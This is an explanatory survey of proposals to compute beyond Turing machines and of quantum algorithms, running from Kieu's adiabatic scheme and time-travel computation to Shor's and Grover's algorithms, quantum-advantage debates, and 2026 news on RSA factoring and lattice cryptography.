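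To get round this, Kieu proposed repeating the experiment with larger and larger T. He claimed that no state other than the ground state could have a probability above ½ at the end. If so, the experimenter could stop as soon as one result clearly turned up more than half the time, because that result had to be the ground state.

Smith (2005), in *Three counterexamples refuting Kieu's plan for "quantum adiabatic hypercomputation"*, showed that this claim is false. Smith had repaired several other errors in the plan. He cut Kieu's construction down to five states, with energies from 1 to 5, and simulated the process with T at about 13.3. The state with energy 2 ended with a probability above 99.9 per cent, and the true ground state with about 1 in 5,000. An experimenter who followed Kieu's rule would have stopped with the wrong answer. Lowering the demands on the rule doesn't help much, since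 another of Smith's examples gives the wrong state a probability above 99.999 per cent.

Kieu confirmed the five-state result with his own software. He later replied in *On the identification of the ground state based on occupation probabilities* that a suitable choice of one parameter always removes the problem in this truncated example. That alone doesn't show that the algorithm works, because a decision procedure needs a rule guaranteed to work for every equation, including those whose answers nobody knows.

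Even with a correct stopping rule, the apparatus would have to be perfect. The equation x² − 2y² = 0 has no solution in positive whole numbers, because √2 is irrational. In the Hamiltonian, the coefficient 2 becomes the strength of a physical interaction. If the laboratory sets it to 1.99996164, about two parts in 100,000 too low, then x = 14,142 and y = 10,000 is an exact solution, and the machine outputs "yes". A more accurate setting only moves the false solutions to larger numbers. Smith proved that no finite accuracy is enough for all equations.

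Part of Kieu's idea is still useful in mathematics. Smith used Kieu's Hamiltonians to show that no algorithm can find the ground-state energy of every such system, even to within ⅓. He also showed that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient evolution time T for every system, unless the systems' evolution over finite times is impossible to simulate. The ground state contains the answer to an undecidable question, but the system may take uncomputably long to reach it. Smith compares this with diamonds in meteorites, which have lasted for billions of years although graphite is believed to be the ground state of carbon.

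Kieu argued that the simulation argument doesn't apply to his proposal because his oscillators have infinitely many states, while a quantum computer with n qubits has only finitely many dimensions. Hodges, in *Can quantum computing solve classically unsolvable problems?*, considers this the central weakness because it requires packing an infinite amount of data into a finite physical system. The wave for the Nth state of an oscillator has N peaks and troughs within roughly the same length, so an instrument with limited resolution misses every state beyond some N. Ordinary physics tolerates such errors because the distant digits of a quantity hardly matter, but for computability they are the only digits that matter. Kieu published a reply to Hodges, but outside critics remained unconvinced. Hagar and Korolev (2007), in *Quantum Hypercomputation*, also rejected the adiabatic proposal and concluded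 that quantum algorithms had so far left the classical notion of computability intact.

### Calude and Pavlov's coin-weighing device

*Transcending the Limits of Turing Computability*, by Adamyan, Calude and Pavlov, translates the halting problem into an equivalent puzzle about coins. A merchant has infinitely many stacks of coins. At most one stack contains false coins, which are slightly heavier than true ones. He may take one coin from each stack and wants to know whether any are false. To represent a program, let the coin from stack i weigh 1 gram, or slightly more if the program halts at step i. There is then a false coin exactly when the program halts.

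In *Coins, Quantum Measurements, and Turing's Barrier*, Calude and Pavlov describe a mathematical "device" for finding it. The device starts with a randomly chosen state that has an entry for every stack, and in each round it multiplies each entry's contribution by the weight of the corresponding coin. A true coin leaves the contribution unchanged, while a false coin that is 1 per cent too heavy doubles it about every 70 rounds. The device clicks when the total has grown by a set amount. A click proves that the program halts. If the device does not click within a time T calculated beforehand, the program very probably runs forever.

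This works for finitely many stacks, though an ordinary computer could simply look at each coin. With infinitely many stacks, the state has to hold infinitely many entries, and the device has to apply infinitely many weights, one for each step the program might take. Those weights must be set somehow, and a builder who sets them by running the program will never finish if the program never halts.

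The amplification is also a problem because the squares of the amplitudes in an ordinary quantum state add up to 1. The amplitudes for later stacks must therefore shrink towards zero, and a false coin far enough along starts with an amplitude too small for any fixed number of rounds to raise above a fixed threshold. Calude and Pavlov get a single T for all stacks by drawing the starting state from random walks, and the later version measures the device's sensitivity by the differences between neighbouring entries. The device also depends on exponential growth, but the state of a closed quantum system never changes length. Calude and Pavlov make no engineering claims and keep the word "device" in quotation marks. They show that a certain infinite mathematical object would detect halting, but they give no reason to think that such an object could exist.

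### Watching an endless computation in a finite time

A machine could complete infinitely many steps in two seconds if it took one second over the first, half a second over the second, a quarter over the third and so on. In that time it could run any program, even one that never stops, and report whether it stops. But after about 144 halvings its steps would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and Hodges notes that the usual structure of space and time is thought to break down at that scale.

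General relativity offers a way to get the same effect without speeding up the computer. Clocks on different paths through spacetime can measure different amounts of time, and in some solutions of Einstein's equations the difference is infinite. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer can travel for a finite time by hers to a point where the computer's entire history is in her past.

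Gábor Etesi and István Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing Computations via Malament–Hogarth Space-Times*, proposed using a rotating black hole to find out whether a program ever stops. The programmer leaves a computer in orbit and falls in. The computer runs the program and sends her a signal if it stops. In the idealised solution for a rotating black hole, any signal the computer ever sends her can reach her by the time she crosses a boundary inside the black hole called the inner horizon. If none has arrived by then, she knows that the program runs forever, though she can't tell anyone outside.

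This scheme breaks no rule of general relativity, so it is a more serious challenge than a machine with arbitrarily fast steps. But light that enters the hole over an infinite time outside reaches the programmer within a finite time, so its frequency and energy grow without limit as she approaches the inner horizon. Most physicists expect this radiation to destroy the smooth inner region the scheme depends on.

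The computer also needs an unlimited tape and an energy supply that never runs out. The black hole must last forever too, but if Stephen Hawking's theory of black hole radiation is right, an isolated hole with the mass of the Sun evaporates in about 10⁶⁷ years. If the computer ran a program for that long without it stopping, we still wouldn't know whether the program would stop later.

### Time travel and Deutsch's consistency condition

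A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads back into its own past. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain such curves, but nobody knows whether they can exist. Creating one where none existed seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density. Any proposal to run a computer on such a curve for an unlimited time and send the answer back to the start must deal with the grandfather paradox. If the computer receives a bit from the future, flips it and sends it back, the bit can be neither 0 nor 1.

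In 1991 David Deutsch proposed avoiding the contradiction by allowing the bit to have probabilities. If it is 1 with probability ½, then after the flip it is still 1 with probability ½, so there is no contradiction. Deutsch required whatever enters the curve to be a fixed point, meaning a probability distribution or quantum state that the computation around the curve leaves unchanged. At least one fixed point exists for any finite number of bits or qubits. The physical process must produce one, and a programmer can choose the computation so that finding a fixed point means solving a hard problem.

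Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, worked out how much this allows when the circuit and the number of bits are polynomial in the input length. Take an ordinary program that uses little memory but a very long time, and suppose for simplicity that it passes through just three configurations, m₁, m₂ and m₃, and then accepts. The curve carries a configuration and one extra bit b. The circuit performs a single step of the program and leaves b alone, except that from m₃ it goes back to m₁ and sets b to the program's verdict, here 1:

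(m₁, b) → (m₂, b) → (m₃, b) → (m₁, 1)

The circuit leaves only one distribution unchanged, which gives probability ⅓ to each of (m₁, 1), (m₂, 1) and (m₃, 1). The second entry, b, is the correct answer in all three pairs. The same circuit works for a program with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, although the circuit performs at most one of them. Computers with closed timelike curves could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

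They could do no more than that. An ordinary computer can imitate the classical version using only polynomial memory, by applying the circuit repeatedly until the configuration must have entered a cycle and then reading the answer. Aaronson and Watrous proved the same limit for quantum circuits, so a quantum computer with such a curve would have no advantage over a classical computer with one. All of these problems are decidable, so solving them would not violate the physical Church-Turing thesis.

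It fails once the strings in the curve can have any length, as Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, showed in 2016. To find out whether a program P halts, the computer takes a string from the curve and treats it as a supposed record of the first t steps of P:

- If the record is correct and shows P halting, send it back unchanged and answer "halts".
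- If the record is correct but P has not yet halted, toss a coin. On heads, add one more step to the record, and on tails, replace it with the blank record of 0 steps. Answer "loops".
- If the record is wrong, replace it with the blank record and answer "loops".

Suppose P halts after two steps. The complete record never changes, and every other record has some chance of growing into it, so the only fixed point gives the complete record probability 1. If P never halts, the only fixed point gives probability ½ to the blank record, ¼ to the record of one step, ⅛ to the record of two steps, and so on. In both cases the answer is right and comes with a finite string, which is usually very short if P runs forever.

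With more elaborate versions, a computer using one curve can solve every problem that an ordinary computer could solve with an oracle for the halting problem. Aaronson and colleagues proved that this is the exact limit for both classical and quantum computers, so even with time travel, neither can decide halting for programs that themselves use a halting oracle.

The result depends on there being no limit on the length of the string in the curve. If one could calculate a bound on its average length, an ordinary computer could do the same job. The result also depends on Deutsch's model. Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a different model that counts only runs in which the curve's contents return to their starting value. Aaronson and colleagues found that a machine in this model can solve only decidable problems if it is certain to stop.

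Noise is a manageable obstacle. If P halts after 100 steps, probability reaches the complete record at a rate of only about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so even a tiny leak back to the blank record would ruin the answer. Error-correcting codes can suppress such leaks by making errors exponentially rarer as the record gets longer.

Deutsch himself raised a more basic doubt. The fixed point must be consistent for the whole physical machine, including its casing and circuit boards. A computer with melted circuits that went round the curve without computing anything would also be consistent, and that might be what happens instead. Deutsch thought this was the natural assumption, while Aaronson and colleagues treat it as an open question about the laws of physics.

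### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that the human brain can do things no Turing machine can. His argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Let F be a formal system with rules that a computer can follow and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Gödel showed how to write a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then F doesn't prove G, so G is true.

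Suppose that some Turing machine could produce exactly the mathematical truths that human mathematicians can establish. Its rules make up a formal system F. Penrose argues that because mathematicians trust their own methods, they can see that F is consistent and hence that its Gödel sentence G is true. But F can't prove G, so the mathematicians have established a truth that the machine can't produce, contrary to the assumption. Penrose concludes that no Turing machine can reproduce human mathematical understanding, and since brains are physical, some physical process must be uncomputable.

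The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made against an earlier version of the argument in 1960, is that the mathematicians may be unable to tell whether F is consistent. Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. F can't prove its own consistency, so to do better than F, the mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. They may well know this for a simple system. But the F in this argument would be an enormous program that describes human mathematical ability, and nobody could tell by reading it that it was consistent, or even that it described them.

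Mathematicians can also be wrong to trust their own methods. Gottlob Frege believed his system for the foundations of arithmetic was sound until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that he means only the conclusions they regard as unassailable after reflection. Even if those conclusions are all consistent, his argument still requires mathematicians to know that a particular program F is consistent. This objection leaves open whether minds are computable, but it means that Gödel's theorem doesn't prove they aren't.

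Penrose's physical proposal is separate from the logical argument. Hodges explains that Penrose looks for uncomputability in measurement. Current quantum theory treats the outcome of a measurement as random, but Penrose suggests that it follows some unknown law that no algorithm can reproduce. This would be new physics, so the simulation argument doesn't rule it out, but nobody has written down the law. Penrose doesn't expect it to give us a machine that answers halting questions on demand.

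### The undecidable spectral gap

The spectral gap of a quantum material is the difference between its lowest energy and the next one up, and it affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf (2015) studied square grids of identical particles in which only neighbours interact, by the same rule everywhere. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such rule, whether the gap stays above some fixed positive value or closes as the grid grows without limit. For each input n to a universal Turing machine, they constructed an interaction whose lowest-energy state contains records of the machine's run on n, and arranged the energies so that whether there is a gap depends on whether the machine halts.

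Making the material for input n and measuring its gap would not solve the halting problem, because the undecidable question is about an infinite grid and every sample is finite. A finite grid has finitely many energy levels, which an ordinary computer can calculate, however slowly. A sample can hold only a limited number of the machine's steps. If the machine would halt later than that, the sample gives no sign of it, and a slightly larger sample might behave quite differently. Relying on the measurement is therefore like running a program for a million steps and guessing that it will never stop. The strengths of the interactions would also have to be exact, because they encode n.

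### What MIP* = RE shows about halting

RE is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers a Turing machine can confirm in finite time, with no limit on how long it takes. The halting problem is one of them. MIP* is a class of problems defined by an interrogation, in which a verifier with an ordinary computer and only polynomial time asks two or more provers random questions. The provers have unlimited computing power. They can't communicate during the questioning, but they may share entangled qubits, whose measurement results are correlated in ways classical systems can't match.

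In *MIP\* = RE* (2020), Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that the two classes are equal. For any program, the verifier can calculate a set of questions to test the provers. If the program halts, the provers have a strategy that always passes. If it runs forever, no strategy passes with probability above ½. The verifier can therefore be convinced in polynomial time that a program halts, even if the program would take longer than the age of the universe to do so.

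The theorem is about checking a claim and doesn't explain how to build the provers. If an engineer built two quantum machines to act as provers and they kept failing the test, this would not establish that the program runs forever, because the machines may have used a bad strategy or too little entanglement. No formula can give the amount of entanglement that would have been enough, because an ordinary computer could then search all strategies up to that size, to sufficient accuracy, and so decide the halting problem. Repeated success would be strong evidence that the program halts, but one could also learn that by running the program for long enough.

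## The case that quantum computers are faster but do not solve NP-complete problems

Quantum computers can't solve problems that Turing machines can't, but they seem to be much faster at some tasks, such as factoring. Most researchers doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT in polynomial time. Shor's factoring algorithm exploits a repeating pattern in multiplication, and nobody has found a comparable pattern in NP-complete problems. An algorithm that ignores patterns can only test candidate solutions. Grover's search cuts the number of tests to roughly its square root, and a theorem shows that no such quantum algorithm can do much better.

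### Factoring 15 by finding a period

In 1994 Shor turned factoring into a problem called period finding. To factor 15, choose a smaller number that shares no factor with it, say 7. Then take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15:

7⁰ → 1, 7¹ → 7, 7² → 4, 7³ → 13, 7⁴ → 1

From here the remainders repeat, so the period is 4. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. The period is even, so this number splits into two factors:

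7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50

The product of 48 and 50 is divisible by 15, but neither number is, so each must share a factor greater than 1 with 15. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and for 50 and 15 it is 5. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for very large numbers.

Some choices, such as 14, fail. The powers of 14 have period 2, and 14² − 1 = 13 × 15. The second factor is a multiple of 15, so the method returns only the trivial factors 1 and 15. The method also fails when the period is odd. But if N is odd and has at least two different prime factors, a random choice works at least half the time, so a few attempts are usually enough.

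Everything so far is classical arithmetic. The obstacle is finding the period, which for a 600-digit number may itself have hundreds of digits, so no computer could list the remainders until they repeat.

### How interference reveals the period

According to Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023), Shor got the idea from a paper by Daniel Simon, who had used superposition to solve a contrived problem. Shor extended the method to period finding.

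For the powers of 7, a quantum computer can put four qubits into an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 15 and compute the remainder of each power in a second set of qubits. If measuring the second set gives 4, the first set then holds only the exponents that lead to 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14, each with amplitude ½. Their spacing is the period, but measuring the first set now would return just one of them. Another run would probably produce a different remainder and an exponent from a different series, so comparing runs wouldn't reveal the spacing.

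The computer instead applies the quantum Fourier transform. This gives every number y from 0 to 15 a new amplitude, which is the sum of four small arrows, one for each exponent x. Each arrow has length ⅛ and is rotated by xy/16 of a full turn. Whole turns don't matter, so an arrow at 1½ turns points the same way as one at ½.

| y | Directions of the four arrows, in turns | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|
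| 1 | ⅛, ⅜, ⅝, ⅞ | 0 |
| 2 | ¼, ¾, ¼, ¾ | 0 |
| 4 | ½, ½, ½, ½ | ½ |

The arrows line up only for y = 0, 4, 8 and 12, and a measurement returns each of these with probability ¼. A different remainder would turn all four arrows by the same extra amount, at least where they line up, so the possible results are the same in every run. Dividing the result by 16 gives 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. Half of the runs succeed because they give ¼ or ¾, which have the period, 4, as their denominator. The result ½ suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out, and 0 gives no information.

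The period doesn't usually divide the number of exponents evenly. The probability is then concentrated near the right fractions, and the computer uses about N² exponents so that a classical calculation can recover the exact fraction. If N has n bits, the exponents take about 2n qubits, and the number of gates grows roughly as n² with the fastest multiplication methods.

The quantum computer has to calculate the powers inside the superposition. In March 2026 popular articles reported that the "JVG algorithm" could break a common form of encryption with only 5,000 physical qubits. Its inventors proposed calculating the powers on a classical computer and loading them into the quantum one. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Before we start on quantum* that there are exponentially many powers, so both steps take exponential time and the scheme looks good only on tiny numbers.

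In 2023, Oded Regev published a variant of Shor's algorithm that improves on the original. Its circuit has only about n¹·⁵ gates, though the computer must run it about √n times. Quanta Magazine describes the variant as the first improvement in how the number of quantum operations grows with the size of the number being factored. Martin Ekerå, a cryptographer at the Swedish National Communications Security Authority, cautioned that it would need more work to beat optimised versions of Shor's algorithm in practice.

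### Why factoring is probably not NP-complete

The yes-or-no version of factoring is to decide whether N has a prime factor of at most k. A program that decides this can be used to find N's smallest prime factor by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes at most about n runs for an n-bit number.

The problem is in NP because a suitable factor proves that the answer is yes. A "no" is also easy to check, given the full prime factorisation. For example, 91 = 7 × 13 shows that 91 has no prime factor of at most 6, since 7 and 13 are prime and a number has only one prime factorisation. A polynomial-time test, known since 2002, can confirm that the factors are prime. Factoring is therefore also in co-NP, the class of problems whose no-answers can be checked in polynomial time when a certificate is supplied.

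If any problem in both NP and co-NP were NP-complete, every problem in NP would also be in co-NP. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short certificate that it is unsatisfiable. Most researchers think some unsatisfiable formulas have no such certificate, so they don't expect factoring to be NP-complete. Factoring can be translated into 3-SAT, but no translation in the other direction is known, so a fast factoring algorithm doesn't give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

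Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for classical computers either. Such a proof would show that P and NP differ, because factoring is in NP. The evidence that factoring is hard is that mathematicians have looked for a fast algorithm for decades without finding one. The evidence for 3-SAT is stronger, because a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, and people have failed to find those too.

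### Grover's search as a rotation

Grover's algorithm, from 1996, needs no repeating pattern. It needs only a circuit that recognises a solution. Suppose that exactly one of N candidates is a solution. The computer starts with an equal superposition of all candidates and repeats two steps:

1. Flip the sign of the solution's amplitude.
2. Replace each amplitude a by 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes.

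With four candidates, of which 10 is the solution, the amplitudes change as follows:

| Stage | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| After the sign flip | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| After step 2, with average ¼ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One round finds the solution with certainty. A classical search may have to test and rule out three candidates before it can conclude that the fourth is the solution.

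The same calculation can be done geometrically by drawing the state as an arrow of length 1. The horizontal axis represents the equal superposition of all wrong candidates, and the vertical axis represents the solution. The square of the arrow's height is the probability of measuring the solution. The arrow starts at an angle θ above the horizontal, where sin θ = 1/√N. The sign flip reflects it across the horizontal axis, to −θ. Step 2 then reflects it across the line of the starting arrow, to 3θ. Each round therefore turns the arrow by 2θ towards the vertical.

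For N = 4, θ is 30°, and one round takes the arrow to 90°. A second round takes it to 150° and the probability of success falls back to ¼, so one has to stop at the right time. If the number of solutions is unknown, stopping after a random number of rounds and trying again increases the total number of rounds by only a constant factor. When N is large, θ is about 1/√N radians, and the arrow reaches the vertical after about (π/4)√N rounds.

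A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, assignments. Grover's algorithm can search them in about 9 × 10¹⁴ rounds. At a billion tests a second, that takes ten days, while a classical computer testing every assignment would take 40 trillion years. But each extra variable still multiplies the number of rounds by √2, so 200 variables need about 10³⁰ rounds. If the quantum and classical computers are equally fast, Grover's algorithm doubles the number of variables that can be searched in a given time, but its running time still grows exponentially.

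Quantum search also gains less from extra hardware than classical search does. A million classical computers can divide the assignments among themselves and finish a million times sooner. If a million quantum computers do the same, each searches a millionth of the assignments but needs only a thousand times fewer rounds.

### Why black-box search needs about √N queries

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can search a black box with substantially fewer queries than Grover's. Their argument compares two boxes, one with no solution and one with a solution at an input the algorithm has hardly queried.

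Suppose an algorithm makes T queries to a box with no solution. At each query, the squares of its amplitudes over the N candidates add up to 1, so over all T queries they add up to T. The average per candidate is T/N, so at least one candidate, say i, has a total of at most T/N.

Now make i the solution and run the algorithm again. A query differs from before only in the sign of i's amplitude, so it moves the state by twice the size of that amplitude. The algorithm's later operations turn this difference without making it longer, just as they turn rounding errors in a simulation. The total difference after T queries is therefore at most twice the sum of i's amplitudes. Given that the squares of these amplitudes add up to at most T/N, their sum is largest when they are all equal. Each is then 1/√N, and the difference between the two final states is at most

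2T/√N

If the algorithm is right with probability at least ⅔ in both cases, it answers "there is a solution" with probability at most ⅓ for the first box and at least ⅔ for the second. Two states can produce such different probabilities only if they are at least ⅓ apart. So 2T/√N must be at least ⅓, which means T is at least √N/6.

For a million candidates, the difference after 100 queries is at most 0.2, which is too small. The theorem requires at least 167 queries, and Grover's algorithm uses about 785. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the minimum is about 1.9 × 10¹⁴. Christof Zalka later closed the gap between the theorem's minimum and Grover's query count by proving that Grover's algorithm is exactly optimal.

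Quantum search is limited because an algorithm can query every candidate at once only by giving each a tiny amplitude, and a query changes the state in proportion to the solution's amplitude.

### What the bound leaves open for real formulas

The bound doesn't apply to algorithms that read a formula's clauses, and even a simple use of the clauses helps. The clause (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a program that works through a 3-SAT formula clause by clause considers at most seven cases for every three variables. For 100 variables, this reduces the number of cases from about 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 1.5 × 10²⁸.

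Better classical algorithms take about 1.31ⁿ steps in the worst case. Leaving out smaller factors, this is about 5 × 10¹¹ steps for 100 variables, fewer than the 9 × 10¹⁴ rounds of Grover's search over all assignments. A quantum computer can also use Grover's method to speed up many of these algorithms, which again takes about the square root and gives roughly 1.14ⁿ. That is a real advantage, but still exponential. (A later section discusses a claimed subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which would be asymptotically faster than Grover search over assignments.)

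The black-box theorem therefore shows that a fast quantum algorithm for 3-SAT would have to exploit the structure of formulas. It can't rule out such an algorithm, and neither can the other oracle results about BQP and NP. A proof that 3-SAT is outside BQP would also prove that it is outside P, which would settle P versus NP.

The rest of the case comes from experience. Aaronson lists the main problems with a known quantum speedup greater than polynomial. They include simulating quantum systems and finding hidden patterns in certain algebraic groups, of which period finding is an example. Several others on his list are artificial black-box problems, or methods whose advantage is hard to preserve when every step of the task is counted. He expects modest benefits for optimisation and machine learning, and he thinks the broad list of applications is close to what it was 25 years ago. New quantum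 algorithms add to the list, but researchers sometimes remove an entry by finding a classical algorithm that does as well.

### Quantum advantage in 2026

A quantum computer demonstrates quantum advantage if it performs a task that existing classical computers can't perform in a reasonable time. The task needn't be useful. In random circuit sampling, for example, the machine runs a randomly chosen circuit many times and returns the strings it measures. Simulating a deep circuit on 100 qubits with a classical computer takes an enormous amount of computation.

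Amit Hagar, one of the critics of Kieu's algorithm, argued in a July 2026 preprint called *The NISQ Trap* that all but one of the flagship demonstrations of this kind had failed within eighteen months. (NISQ stands for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum", the kind of hardware that exists now.) Researchers either reproduced the result classically or found that the task had a structure that makes it easy to simulate. Hagar argued that this pattern is to be expected, because circuits simple enough for noisy hardware tend to be simple enough for classical methods.

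Aaronson disagreed in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026) and other posts that summer. The classical algorithm that Hagar cited against random circuit sampling still takes time exponential in the circuit's depth. Recent experiments by Google and Quantinuum used deep circuits on about 100 qubits, and Quantinuum's gates were accurate enough for the output to be mostly signal. The main weakness Aaronson sees in these experiments is that checking the samples directly seems as hard as producing them.

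Other experiments produce a number that a second quantum computer can check. Google's "OTOC" experiment, the one exception that Hagar allowed, runs a circuit forwards, disturbs a qubit, and runs the circuit backwards to measure how far the disturbance has spread. Quantinuum and Google have also simulated the Fermi–Hubbard model, which describes electrons moving on a grid. Classical computers can easily simulate the model in one dimension, but in two dimensions quantum machines now apparently provide the best available estimates of some quantities. In August the start-up Qedma and IBM announced an advantage in simulating a periodically driven quantum system with 74 qubits.

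Aaronson concludes that quantum advantage is no longer in doubt unless someone finds a much better classical algorithm. He has a financial interest, having announced in July that he was investing in start-ups in fields including quantum computing. None of these experiments solved an NP-complete problem. They are evidence against the extended Church-Turing thesis, but not proof, because no theorem rules out a fast classical simulation.

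### The machine needed to break RSA

RSA is an encryption system whose public keys contain the product of two large primes. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. A standard key today has 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and Shor's algorithm would break it on a large enough quantum computer.

Current machines make too many errors. If one gate in a thousand fails, a circuit of 10,000 gates runs without error about once in 22,000 attempts, and factoring an RSA key takes billions of operations. Error correction addresses this by spreading one logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly detecting and repairing faults. It works only if the accuracy of the physical gates exceeds a certain threshold. In December 2025 Aaronson reported that several kinds of hardware had reached two-qubit gates with an accuracy above 99.9 per cent, at or beyond that threshold.

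Craig Gidney of Google estimated in May 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. Jacobs, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, compares this with an estimate of about 20 million qubits a few years earlier. Gidney saved qubits by doing the arithmetic approximately and packing the error-corrected qubits more densely. The machine would have to be far larger than any existing one and run for about five days without interruption.

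The estimate also shows that Grover's search is far from practical use. A machine that performed ten billion operations in five days would need about 1,200 years for the 9 × 10¹⁴ rounds of the 100-variable search, even if each round took a single operation.

Shor's algorithm has so far factored only numbers such as 15, as critics of the field often point out. Aaronson considers this a poor measure of progress, because he expects machines to factor steadily larger numbers once error correction works well enough to factor 15 reliably. In November 2025 he called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected machine would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election, and said that factoring 15 would count. He also warned that people who estimate the resources needed to break real encryption will at some point stop publishing, so public estimates may lag behind what is known.

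### Classical factoring records and Google's new algorithm

The largest numbers factored in a public challenge were factored by classical computers. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the work took about 4,900 days of graphics processor time and cost an estimated $414,000. AI agents helped to write and tune the code. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that later that month, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used the company's model Claude to help factor an 896-bit number in about ten days on thousands of chips.

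RSA-260 was factored with an old method, the general number field sieve, running on faster hardware with better software. By the usual formula for this method, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 90 billion times as much work as RSA-260, or roughly a trillion GPU-years.

That formula rests on unproved assumptions about how certain numbers factor. On 25 November 2026 Google released a paper that claims to remove them. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that an AI system called Cogentic, based on Google's Gemini 4 model, produced the proof with no human input beyond the first prompt. The best previous guarantee dated from 1992 and was the work of Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance. Number theorists write such bounds as

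L[a, c] = e^(c (ln N)ᵃ (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ)

where the exponent a matters most for very large N. A value of 0 means polynomial time in the number of digits, and 1 means exponential time. Google's paper lowers the guaranteed bound from L[½, 1] to L[⅓, 105].

The constant 105 makes the new bound useless for actual keys. With smaller terms left out, the formulas give these numbers of steps for 2,048 bits:

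| Method | Status of the bound | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by every number up to √N | Proved | 10³⁰⁸ |
| Lenstra and Pomerance, 1992 | Proved | 10⁴⁴ |
| Google, 2026 | Proof claimed | 10¹⁹²⁰ |
| General number field sieve | Relies on unproved assumptions | 10³⁵ |

By the same calculation, Google's guarantee becomes better than the 1992 one only for numbers of about 60 trillion bits, which would take more than seven terabytes to store. An algorithm may run much faster than its guarantee, but Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, does not think the result provides a faster attack. In BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), he describes it as a proof of the running time of the existing number field sieve. Infobae reports that Aaronson also called the result important in theory but of no practical use for breaking encryption.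 The paper says that the system formalised its proof in Lean, but Google had not released the Lean files with the paper, so outsiders could not yet repeat the machine check.

Some attacks on RSA avoid factoring. In September 2026, researchers in San Diego and Nancy described one that works on "textbook" RSA, a version without the usual protective padding. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that it cuts the work for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. The attacker must first get the key's owner to process billions of chosen numbers. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with researchers from institutions in the same two cities, made an attack on 1,024-bit signatures 1,600 times faster. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), this attack requires control of about half of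 the signed data and does not put 2,048-bit keys at risk.

### The cryptography reports of November 2026

On 24 November, in a comment on his blog that he later struck out, Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a polynomial-time classical factoring algorithm. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, said he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that AI laboratories had unpublished results that would matter for cryptography. He had seen no details and was much less sure what the results were. Within days a rumour was circulating on social media that a laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. No laboratory has claimed this, and nobody has publicly demonstrated it.

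On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a different kind of encryption and attributed the results to unreleased Claude models. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position can be very hard when you have only an awkward description of the grid. Cryptographers chose such problems for new encryption standards because Shor's algorithm doesn't solve them. Two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns allow shorter keys.

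The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves the structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, a bound such as n raised to a power of log n. At n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that he expected it to be a significant advance in quantum algorithms if correct.

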